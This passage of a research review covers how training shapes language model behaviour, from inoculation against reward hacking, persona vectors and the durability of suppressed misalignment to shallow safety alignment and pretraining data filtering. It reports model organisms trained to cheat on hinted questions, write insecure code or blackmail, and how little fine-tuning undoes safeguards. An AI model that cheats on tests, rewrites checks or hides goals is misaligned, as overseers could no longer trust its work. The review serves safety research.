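The model seemed to accept the message, as it described reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debates. After learning to cheat, however, it was more misaligned than the models that had never seen the documents, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55. The documents had made the model somewhat misaligned even before RL, mainly in the blackmail test, but the difference remained when the researchers left that test out.

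Jose and Stastny argue that such documents can create a new association more easily than they can override an old one. In a control experiment, documents linking reward hacking to particular ethical stances did lead models trained to cheat to adopt those stances. The link between cheating and bad character is presumably much older and better supported in the pretraining text.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) avoids the associations of existing words by inventing a new one. The researchers added a new token to the vocabulary of a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 base model to name a special mode. Midtraining included 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave badly in this mode but well otherwise. The researchers then taught the model to hold conversations and fine-tuned it on about 18,000 examples of risky financial,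 medical and sporting advice, with a system prompt that put it in this mode.

The table shows average misalignment rates afterwards, when the system prompt did not contain the invented token.

| Model and prompt | Risky advice | Other misalignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| No special midtraining, ordinary prompt | 49% | 41% |
| Special midtraining, ordinary prompt | 21% | 17% |
| Special midtraining, "sandbox mode" | 38% | 27% |
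| Special midtraining, "simulation mode" | 43% | 33% |
| Special midtraining, "quarantine mode" | 51% | 37% |

The midtraining more than halved misalignment under the ordinary prompt, while harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still spread to other contexts. But prompts that mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary words brought misalignment back to roughly the level of a model with no protection. The same prompts had almost no effect before the fine-tuning on risky advice.

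Documents in which the special mode only made an AI talk about baking also reduced misalignment, though by less. This suggests that part of the benefit came from training in one labelled context and testing in another, rather than from what the documents taught about misbehaviour.

Ordinary inoculation prompting did better than the document-based method on risky advice and about equally well on the other tests. The settings that worked for the 120-billion-parameter model did not work reliably at 30 billion or 550 billion, and using six times as many documents gave worse results. But in one RL experiment, a broad mix of documents kept misalignment low in every run, and inoculation prompting failed in at least one. The document-based method is a useful test of whether earlier training can steer later generalisation, but developers have little reason yet to prefer it to inoculation prompting.

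### Trait representations from pretraining

If training selects among existing characters, the change should be visible in representations that formed during pretraining. Researchers have looked for these representations in two main ways.

One uses persona vectors, a method from Chen and colleagues (2025). A researcher collects responses that show a trait, such as cruelty, and responses that show its opposite. The persona vector is the difference between the average internal activations for the two sets:

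v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting a multiple should weaken it. Lambert points out that subtraction could counter trait changes caused by fine-tuning.

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed these vectors at 17 points in the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining. The vectors for evil, flattery and rudeness formed much earlier than the one for humour, which was barely detectable by the end. Adding vectors from the base model to the fully post-trained model produced the same traits.

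The directions change during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones. This is well above the near-0 similarity expected of two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, but far below the 1 of identical directions. So pretraining sets a rough direction early and refines it later. A replication with another model, Apertus 8B, gave similar results.

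These experiments show that the directions can produce traits, but not that fine-tuning works through them. Wang and colleagues addressed this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity increased most after GPT-4o learned to give bad answers, and tested each by adding it to the original model's activations.

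The feature with the strongest effect is called the toxic persona. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Its activity also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the experiments. In models trained on mixed data, its activity rose when only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which the tests found no misaligned answers.

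Several other influential features relate to sarcasm. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated these features more, and gave more absurd answers, than models trained on subtly wrong advice. So different kinds of bad data can strengthen different characters, as the persona rule suggests.

Lu and others, cited by Marks and colleagues, found an axis in activation space that corresponds to the Assistant, with helpful, professional characters at one end. The axis is already present in base models. Steering a chat model towards the other end can make it stop identifying as an AI.

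This is good evidence that pretrained representations are part of the mechanism, but it doesn't show that they are all of it. Wang and colleagues trained their autoencoder on pretraining text, so it was bound to find features that occur there. Similarly, Marks and colleagues acknowledge that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would lead researchers to find them more often.

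### How much the persona explains

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant persona is an important part of how current assistants behave, but unsure how much of that behaviour it leaves unexplained. They describe a range of views on whether the network has goals apart from those of the characters it simulates.

On the operating system view, the network is like a simulation program and has no goals of its own. Any goals belong to the character it simulates. If that view is right, giving the Assistant character good intentions would solve most of the problem.

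According to the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional alien creature, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant character only as long as that serves them. If this is right, someone who understood the Assistant perfectly could still fail to predict what the system would do in an unusual situation.

The router view, which lies in between, is that post-training might create a simple mechanism for switching between characters. In a system trained to keep users engaged, for example, the mechanism could switch characters whenever a user seemed bored. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even though no single character had that goal.

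Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a code file and wrote the rest of the file. This counts against the more extreme shoggoth views, because a network with strong goals of its own might be expected to show them outside the chat format too.

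Other results are hard to reconcile with a strict operating system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide the next task. Heads would mean a probability puzzle, and tails would mean writing a program for poisoning a water supply. The model continued the user's text with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, its base model typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about a coin that the user, not the Assistant, was flipping. The Assistant's traits might have influenced how the model predicts other text, or the network might have acquired preferences of its own, but the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

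A thought experiment in the same paper suggests a way to test which kind of character a model has learned to simulate. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies. It could also switch, for that topic only, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. If the model is simulating a liar, it should become more deceptive on other topics, and features for deception should be active when it answers. If it is switching characters, neither should happen, but it should seem ignorant of other recent events while discussing the Olympics.

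The persona model may explain less of a language model's behaviour as post-training grows. Game-playing networks have learned to pursue goals through reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to imitate, so this kind of training can create goal-directed behaviour that does not come from personas. Marks and colleagues did not find the persona model any less useful during 2025, when post-training expanded a great deal, but they think it could become less useful.

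### Consequences for removing behaviours

Behaviours are linked, so training that changes one often changes others. Rewarding the coding agent for rewriting tests could make it less trustworthy in tasks unrelated to code. Narrow training can also reduce unwanted behaviour elsewhere. Wang and colleagues found that training on a small amount of correct health advice almost eliminated the misalignment caused by training on insecure code, but their result doesn't establish whether the misalignment was erased or only suppressed.

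Well-meant training can have unwanted side effects. Suppose a developer wants a model to keep its system prompt confidential. Training the model to say it doesn't know what the prompt contains would work, but that reply is a lie, and the persona rule predicts that training on it would make the Assistant more dishonest. Training the model to say it can't share the contents would protect the prompt equally well without that risk.

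How far a trait spreads also depends on where training changes the network. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), the rate at which models showed a persona outside the training domain often varied regularly with the rate inside it. For a given rate inside the domain, an unsafe persona spread more when fine-tuning changed only a few early layers than when it changed only later ones. Developers might therefore be able to limit side effects by choosing which layers to train, without changing the data. A rule based only on character would not account for this possibility.

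Removing a model's representation of a trait such as cruelty would be much harder than changing how often it is active. The model also uses that representation to write villains and recognise abuse, and such representations form almost at the start of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that SFT made Olmo 3 more resistant to steering towards rudeness, but not towards evil or flattery. Resistance to those came later, with DPO, and even then steering vectors from pretraining still worked.

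## Whether fine-tuning erases a behaviour or only suppresses it

Fine-tuning can quickly stop a model from showing a behaviour, but the internal representations behind it last much longer. While they remain, a little further training can often bring the behaviour back. Continued fine-tuning can eventually destroy the representations too, but most fine-tuning probably ends long before that.

### Wrappers around old abilities

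Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of this in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They pretrained a small model to count how often a given letter, usually *a*, appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b* on strings in which *b* appeared exactly once more than *a*. The model could get the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one, and several tests suggested that it had learned something like this. They call such a small change on top of an existing ability a wrapper.

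Removing 5 to 15 neurons made the model go back to counting *a* and get worse at counting *b*. A linear probe could still recover the number of *a*s from the model's activations. Retraining on the original task restored perfect accuracy after about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had learned to count *b* but not *a* needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate. If pretraining had included many examples of counting *b*, the old behaviour returned within 100 to 1,000 steps.

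Fine-tuning at a learning rate ten times higher sometimes weakened the old ability more, making the count of *a* harder to recover with a probe.

Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned small models that write short English stories to leave out plot twists. The control was a model whose pretraining stories contained no twists. The most effective procedure reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as the control's. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the share was 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. After 300 steps, the shares were 69% and 44%, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Other procedures had left twists in as many as 69% of stories, so the fast recovery of those models is weaker evidence that fine-tuning had only suppressed the ability.

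### Two timescales of forgetting

Luo and colleagues used the artificial grammar and the two probes introduced earlier to measure how long a suppressed ability lasts if fine-tuning continues, which the experiments above didn't establish.

In the main experiment, each sequence starts as one of 24 symbols. Rules replace each symbol with a pair of symbols, and four rounds of this produce a string of 16 tokens. Every symbol has six interchangeable pairs that can replace it, like six ways to express one idea. The model learned all six in pretraining. The fine-tuning text used only three of them and contained no new rules, and fine-tuning added no explicit penalty for using the other three.

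The model's use of the deleted rules soon fell from about one half to near zero. It stopped using the rules for the smallest units first. Each higher level of the grammar took about 1.7 times as long as the one below it, a factor equal to the square root of the number of rules kept.

On the representation probe, the model's internal states for kept and deleted expressions stayed almost identical to each other for orders of magnitude more training steps. Given a context written with deleted rules, the model could also still predict a continuation in the kept rules almost as well as possible. This ability declined only when the two sets of internal states began to separate.

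The two changes also depend differently on the learning rate, η. The optimiser in these experiments, Adam, rescales its updates so that each step moves a weight by roughly η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the steps all go in the same direction, the distance covered after *t* steps is about η · t. If their directions are random, many cancel out, and the distance is only about η · √t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance *d* is therefore

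- d / η for steady movement
- (d / η)² for random movement

Luo and colleagues measured how long training took to suppress the deleted rules and to lose their representations, using three learning rates spanning a factor of ten. A learning rate ten times smaller makes steady movement of the weights take 10 times as long and random movement 100 times as long. The time to suppress the rules scaled as expected for steady movement, and the time to lose their representations scaled as expected for random movement. This suggests that the training signal suppresses a behaviour directly, whereas the representations decay because noise from randomly sampled training batches accumulates in the weights.

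A further test supports this explanation. Luo and colleagues changed the training loss so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The model's use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate instead of continuing to fall, but the representations of those rules decayed on the same schedule as before. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented this decay, while weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero, could speed it up. Neither method had much effect on how fast the behaviour disappeared.

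Long fine-tuning can erase what supports a behaviour, but it would be a poor way to remove one on purpose. The erasure comes from random drift in the weights, which doesn't target the unwanted behaviour and would presumably also damage other abilities that the fine-tuning data doesn't exercise.

### What relearning and prompting can miss

Luo and colleagues retrained their model on the full grammar from different points in the fine-tuning to test how quickly it relearned. If retraining began after the behaviour was lost but before the representations decayed, the model relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them. Most of this advantage was gone if retraining began after the representations had decayed.

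However, relearning began to slow while the representations were still intact, because continued fine-tuning made the deleted rules less and less probable. Rules at the lowest level always took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. A developer who sees slow relearning can't conclude from this alone that the representations are gone.

Prompting can also fail to reveal suppressed behaviours. When Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence containing deleted rules, it wrote the second half almost entirely with kept rules, even though it could still interpret the deleted ones. If context worked simply as evidence of which of two grammars was in use, the deleted rules should have come back.

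### Two languages

Luo and colleagues tested natural language by pretraining a 34-million-parameter model on documents that switched at random between English and French, then fine-tuning it on English alone. French almost vanished from the model's output well before 100 steps of fine-tuning. To measure what remained, they compared the model's internal states for ordinary French sentences with those for the same sentences with the words shuffled. The two became more alike only after about 100 steps, a sign that the model was losing its knowledge of French.

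Retraining on both languages gave a similar result. Models given up to about 100 steps of English-only training recovered their French almost immediately, while those given 1,000 or more relearned it about as slowly as a model that had only ever learned English would pick it up. Experiments with English and Turkish, whose grammars differ more, showed the same pattern.

Luo and colleagues describe the gap between the two timescales as a general phenomenon, but their evidence from larger models is weaker. When they fine-tuned coding models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to use only one style of indentation or text formatting, they found a similar gap only "in limited cases". They did not test reinforcement learning.

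### Three criteria for lasting suppression

A developer who discovers an unwanted behaviour late in training needs to know which method will keep it from returning. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave.

One model learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions from 2,000 fine-tuning examples. In 80% of them, the question included a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen option E, and the training response followed the hint. The other model learned from 6,000 examples of insecure code and became broadly misaligned, the effect described in the previous section. Only the cheating has a clear trigger that a developer can train against.

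He and colleagues judged each method by how far it reduced the behaviour, how well the reduction survived further training, and how much of the model's general ability remained. They measured cheating by the exploit rate. Among the questions the model answers correctly without a hint, this is the share on which it switches to the planted wrong answer when shown a hint.

They compared these methods:

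- **SFT** trains the model on 1,000 new questions with hints, paired with sound reasoning and the right answer.
- **GRPO** rewards right answers and penalises planted ones.
- **Gradient-ascent unlearning** runs training in reverse on the cheating examples, making them less likely, while ordinary training on questions without hints protects other abilities.
- **PEARL** is their own variant of GRPO, in which some of the model's responses start partway through a cheating response.

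Ordinary RL rarely samples a behaviour that has become uncommon, so the model gets little practice at recovering once it has started to cheat. PEARL therefore stores cheating responses from the misaligned model before suppression begins. During RL, the model answers each prompt from the beginning and also continues stored responses that have been cut off at random points. Only the continuation earns a reward, so the model learns to return to honest reasoning after a bad start.

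The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters. Before suppression, the cheating model had an exploit rate of 70.3% and answered 45.5% of questions correctly without hints.

| Method | Accuracy without hints | Exploit rate | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 57.2% | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
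| GRPO | 56.1% | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 44.7% | not given | not given |
| PEARL | 58.7% | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

SFT and GRPO looked successful at first, but retraining on cheating examples brought the exploit rate back to about half its original level. Even retraining on unrelated reasoning data instead roughly doubled the exploit rate. PEARL did better on both tests, although the cheating returned in about a fifth of cases after retraining on cheating examples.

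The smaller Qwen3-4B gave different results. SFT reduced its exploit rate from 71.9% to 3.9%, and PEARL to 1.6%. After training on 500 new cheating examples, both versions had a rate of about 7.5%, but after 2,000, plain SFT was more durable. He and colleagues attribute this to the clear trigger, which lets SFT train directly against the behaviour. That can't be the whole explanation, since the trigger was equally clear for GPT-OSS-20B, where PEARL was more durable.

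The Qwen results also show why one criterion isn't enough. Gradient ascent had the lowest exploit rate, at 0.6%, but the model then answered only 0.7% of questions with hints correctly. It had stopped choosing the planted answer but had not gone back to the correct one. GRPO alone failed, with an exploit rate of 74.8%, probably because the model cheated so consistently that its samples contained few honest answers to reinforce. A short round of SFT before GRPO fixed this but somewhat reduced accuracy.

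### Durability of broad misalignment

For the model trained on insecure code, He and colleagues had no trigger to target, so they used 500 general safety examples for the suppression. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to eight open-ended questions, after suppression and after retraining on insecure code. The first row is the original GPT-OSS-20B, which had not previously been trained on insecure code or put through suppression.

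| Model | Before retraining | After 2,000 examples | After 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5% | 13.3% | 26.5% |
| SFT | 3.8% | 7.2% | 14.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 4.3% | 9.4% | 14.1% |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 3.2% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| PEARL after brief SFT | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The misaligned model's rate was 29.5% at the start. PEARL's suppression lasted best, and scores from judge models not used in its training largely supported this. On 48 other questions, PEARL's rate after 18,000 examples was 2.0%, compared with 10.4% for SFT.

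All the suppressed models were harder to retrain into misalignment than the original model was. Slower relearning could mean that no trace of the misalignment was left, but the suppression data also taught the models to behave well on questions like those in the test, which would slow relearning whether or not a trace remained. He et al. didn't examine internal representations, so their results show how durable the suppression is but not whether anything was erased.

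Part of PEARL's advantage may come from extra computation, since it uses up to three times as many sampled responses as GRPO. When the number of sampled responses was matched, GRPO without the initial SFT reached 1.5% misalignment after 18,000 examples, and PEARL reached 0.12%. So starting from bad responses does seem to help with this behaviour. The evidence from the cheating test is less clear, because GRPO with eight samples per prompt instead of four ended at "over 20%", which may be close to PEARL's 21.8%.

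Both behaviours came from a few thousand fine-tuning examples. A habit learned in pretraining may come from far more text and depend on representations that serve many other purposes, so it could be harder to suppress permanently. However, the original GPT-OSS-20B already had an exploit rate of 26.1%, so in the case of cheating, fine-tuning strengthened an existing tendency to trust hints.

### Safety training in the first few tokens

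Suppression is fragile, possibly because safety training mainly changes how a response begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*.

Base models, which have had no safety training, rarely give harmful responses when they are made to begin with a refusal. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of harmful requests. When researchers made each response begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. The models had already learned from pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve nearly all of its visible effect by making the opening words more likely.

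Qi and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions, token by token, on harmful answers. The KL divergence between the models' predictions was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Consistent with this, the chat models often completed a harmful answer when the response already contained the beginning of one.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse once it has started a harmful answer. People who write example refusals don't begin them with half a harmful answer, and RL rarely samples such openings, a gap that PEARL tries to fill.

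Shallow alignment would also explain why so little fine-tuning can undo safety training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a mathematical reason for the concentration. Once a refusal has begun, a base model can already predict much of the rest, so the later tokens produce little error to learn from. Suppose that after some point the model gives each correct next token a probability above 1 − ε. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of its predictions there is smaller than

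C · √(2ε)

where C is a limit on how strongly the weights affect the network's scores. With ε at 0.02, the limit is 0.2 C. On real refusals, however, the probabilities settled at only around 0.5. With ε at 0.5 the formula gives C, which is no reduction at all. The theorem describes an idealised case, and the measurements support only a weaker version of it, in which later tokens provide less to learn from than early ones. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion and describes safety training as unfinished at later positions.

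### Limits of the shallow-alignment account

Other training methods can affect later parts of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary DPO with a version that presents the preference data in stages. Averaged over three models, the staged version suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly between positions 20 and 100. So shallowness is an avoidable result of how developers usually train language models.

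*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model still has the knowledge to recognise a harmful response when it is deep into writing one, but often doesn't act on it. Researchers inserted the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn into the middle of a response and examined the model's activations at those tokens. The further the response had gone, the more clearly the activations distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones.

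Deeper training doesn't necessarily last either. Qi et al. proposed training on examples that start harmfully and then switch to a refusal, which made models more robust to several common attacks. He et al. adapted this method to their cheating model. After training on 2,000 new cheating examples, the model had an exploit rate of 35.4%, almost the same as the 35.5% for plain SFT, so seeing examples of recovery was not enough in this test. PEARL may have done better because the model practised recovery in its own words, or because it used more samples.

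Lyu and colleagues add that, besides the problem of depth, a model that tends to continue in the manner of the preceding text can go wrong at any point in a response, so it needs to be able to recover at any point. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, concludes that the evidence supports shallow alignment in selected models and settings but does not establish that post-training changes only a model's style.

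### Elasticity

A different explanation focuses on how much more text a model sees in pretraining than in later stages. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that further fine-tuning tends to return an aligned model to its pretraining behaviour, a tendency they call elasticity.

Their theory treats a language model as a compression program, because text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. A model of limited size has to divide its capacity between datasets. When a small new dataset disturbs this balance, the theory predicts that the change in fit to each older dataset is inversely proportional to its size:

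(size of dataset) × (change in KL divergence from it) ≈ the same value for every dataset

If the pretraining data is 1,000 times larger than the alignment data, further fine-tuning should worsen the model's fit to the alignment data 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker spring stretches more under the same force.

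Ji and colleagues' experiments matter more than their proof, because the theorem assumes that the model compresses all the datasets jointly, whereas developers train on them one after another. The theorem also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, which the researchers name as its main theoretical limitation.

In one experiment, researchers saved three checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on responses from the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721.

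In another experiment, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe conversation or positive film reviews, then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial drop was steeper in larger models (across a range of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in models with more pretraining (2 to 3 trillion tokens). *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this work and suggests that fine-tuning examples far from the aligned model's own predictions contribute most to the return of the earlier behaviour.

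### Whether pretraining causes the rebound

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the rebound without giving pretraining a special role. In their theory, the change in a model's behaviour during SFT has two parts. One is the pull of the new training data. The other, which they call the rebound force, depends on the model's current behaviour. In its simplest form it is

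−a · N₊ + (1 − a) · N₋

Here *a* is the probability that the model gives an aligned response. N₊ measures how narrow its aligned responses are, and N₋ does the same for its misaligned ones. Each is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens, so it equals 1 if one token is certain and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely.

Suppose a model refuses harmful requests 90% of the time, always with the same opening word, and its harmful answers open in ten equally likely ways, each with a probability of 1%. The rebound force is −0.9 + 0.01, or −0.89, a strong push away from refusal. If its refusals also opened in ten equally likely ways, the force would be only −0.08. Varied refusals should therefore last longer, and experiments that varied the diversity of the training data were consistent with this.

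The formula works in both directions, so a model that nearly always misbehaves in the same way gets an equally strong push towards good behaviour. Huang and colleagues observed reversals both ways in experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and the tone of text. They also found that models regained alignment faster the second time, even after other fine-tuning had weakened it. A pull towards pretraining alone wouldn't explain this, because it would work against alignment both times. The faster recovery suggests that fine-tuning can suppress good behaviour without erasing it, as it can with bad behaviour.

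The theory assumes that the way training on one example affects others stays roughly stable, which researchers have checked only for limited amounts of fine-tuning. It also doesn't rule out an additional effect of pretraining, and Ji and colleagues' finding that the rebound grows with the amount of pretraining remains unexplained.

Tests by He and colleagues with unrelated reasoning data fit the idea of a pull towards an earlier state, although the researchers did not set out to test it. The original GPT-OSS-20B followed misleading hints fairly often, and the reasoning data raised the suppressed models' exploit rates towards that level. The original was rarely misaligned on open-ended questions, and the same data reduced the SFT model's misalignment on them from 3.6% to 0.9%. If such a pull exists, it makes behaviours that appeared late in training easier to remove and behaviours from pretraining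 harder to remove. Tests on implanted behaviours would then overstate how durable suppression is for behaviours learned in pretraining.

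## Filtering knowledge out of the pretraining data

Developers can filter pretraining data by removing text on a dangerous subject before training begins. The main argument for doing this is that fine-tuning on unrelated text can revive knowledge a model has learned to withhold, but not knowledge it never had. In experiments, models trained on filtered data know much less about the removed subject than models trained on unfiltered data, and about as much about most others. They can still pick up the missing knowledge from a prompt that contains it, or from further training on text that covers it.

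### How a filter works

A filter needs examples of what to remove and what to keep. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) wanted models that lack knowledge related to biological weapons. They started with 24,453 papers on that subject and 66,360 on general biology. Both sets come from WMDP, a benchmark that uses fairly harmless questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues used these papers to train a classifier, a small model that estimates how likely a document is to be about the target subject. A classifier trained only on papers may miss the same facts in other kinds of text, so they also used a language model to rewrite papers as lectures, exams and articles, and added about 75,000 web documents labelled by another model.

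The developer then chooses a threshold and removes every document that scores above it. Suppose that 10,000 documents in a million are dangerous. With invented error rates, two thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Dangerous documents removed | Dangerous documents missed | Harmless documents removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 8,000 | 2,000 | 4,950 |
| Low | 9,800 | 200 | 49,500 |

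Recall is the share of dangerous documents that the filter removes, here 80% at the higher threshold and 98% at the lower one. Precision is the share of removed documents that are dangerous, here 62% and 17% respectively. Lowering the threshold removes 1,800 more dangerous documents but also 44,550 more harmless ones. Harmless documents are 99 times as common, so even a small error rate removes many of them.

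Running a classifier over a whole pretraining corpus takes a lot of compute, so O'Brien and colleagues first screened documents with a list of 6,178 technical terms. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The classifier checked only the rest, and the most thorough version of this filter added 0.83% to the compute used for training.

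On labelled test documents, the word list alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44%. Its precision on ordinary web text is probably much lower. The list flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents, and adding the classifier with a threshold of 0.5 cut that to 0.9%. O'Brien and colleagues used a much lower threshold of 0.0105 in their main experiments because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

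A classifier that does well on test documents can still make a poor filter. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) compared six types of classifier at Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best on synthetic test documents. But when they used it as a second check on real pretraining data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on dangerous knowledge than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect the real documents differed too much from the synthetic ones.

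### Removing dangerous biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in midtraining. They replaced the documents they filtered out with others, so every model was trained on the same amount of text. The table compares the unfiltered model with one filtered using only the word list and another that also used the classifier during midtraining, to keep harmless documents that the word list had flagged.

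| Filter | Dangerous biology, multiple choice | Dangerous biology, answers judged separately | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list, with classifier in midtraining | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score 25% on either biology test. General ability is the average of four benchmarks covering academic knowledge, common sense and reading.

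On the multiple-choice test, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing. Some of that margin may come from skill at taking tests rather than knowledge. For example, always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original WMDP biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain. In the second test, the model judges each answer without seeing the others, which makes such clues harder to use. The filtered models scored close to chance on that test.

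Filtering did not clearly lower the models' scores on general benchmarks. However, filtering with the word list removed more than 8% of the documents, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect the models in ways standard benchmarks don't detect.

### Resistance to further training

To measure tamper resistance, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the dangerous-biology papers for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training safeguards they tested. In earlier studies, fine-tuning had usually undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

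Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology gave a cleaner comparison, because a model could learn few of the missing facts from it. This fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous text, but it did not change the filtered models' scores on dangerous biology. This supports the view that circuit breaking had suppressed the knowledge, while filtering had kept the models from learning it.

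The resistance is modest in absolute terms, since the 305 million tokens amount to about 0.06% of the text used to train the model. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such run would cost less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing is unlikely to be much of an obstacle, but think that getting good data might be. The WMDP datasets and tests, for example, cost more than $200,000 to create.

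That protection is weaker where the data are already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein sequence models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, leaving out viral proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but barely affected their predictions of others. Further training on the omitted sequences restored the lost performance, and the computing for even the largest model cost less than $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models.

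### Information supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it reads in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the abstract. The filtered models performed well with the abstract in the prompt, so they could still read and apply scientific text even though they lacked the facts.

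Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, so the two methods complement each other. None of the models withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

This weakness matters more now that many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the information with a search tool could also read it without a model's help. But a capable model could still explain what it found or combine several sources. The same property can be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, because it could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

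### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole document, even if only one sentence is a problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a closely related subject to keep.

One example is an article about growing vegetables without soil, which briefly mentions illnesses caused by *E. coli* and salmonella. A document filter would either keep that passage or throw away the whole article. A token filter can remove the medical words and keep the rest. This matters because a model can learn from many short passages. GPT-2, for example, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

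Rathi and Radford tried two ways of filtering out medical tokens, neither of which trains the model to predict them. Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text, so the model still reads them. Token removal replaces each one with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps the surrounding text coherent, but the model may learn something from the tokens it reads.

Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents because the meaning of a word such as "virus" depends on its context. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into separate features. They picked out 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to capture phrases such as "insert the catheter". They used these labels to train a classifier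 with 224 million parameters, which reads text in both directions and needs much less compute.

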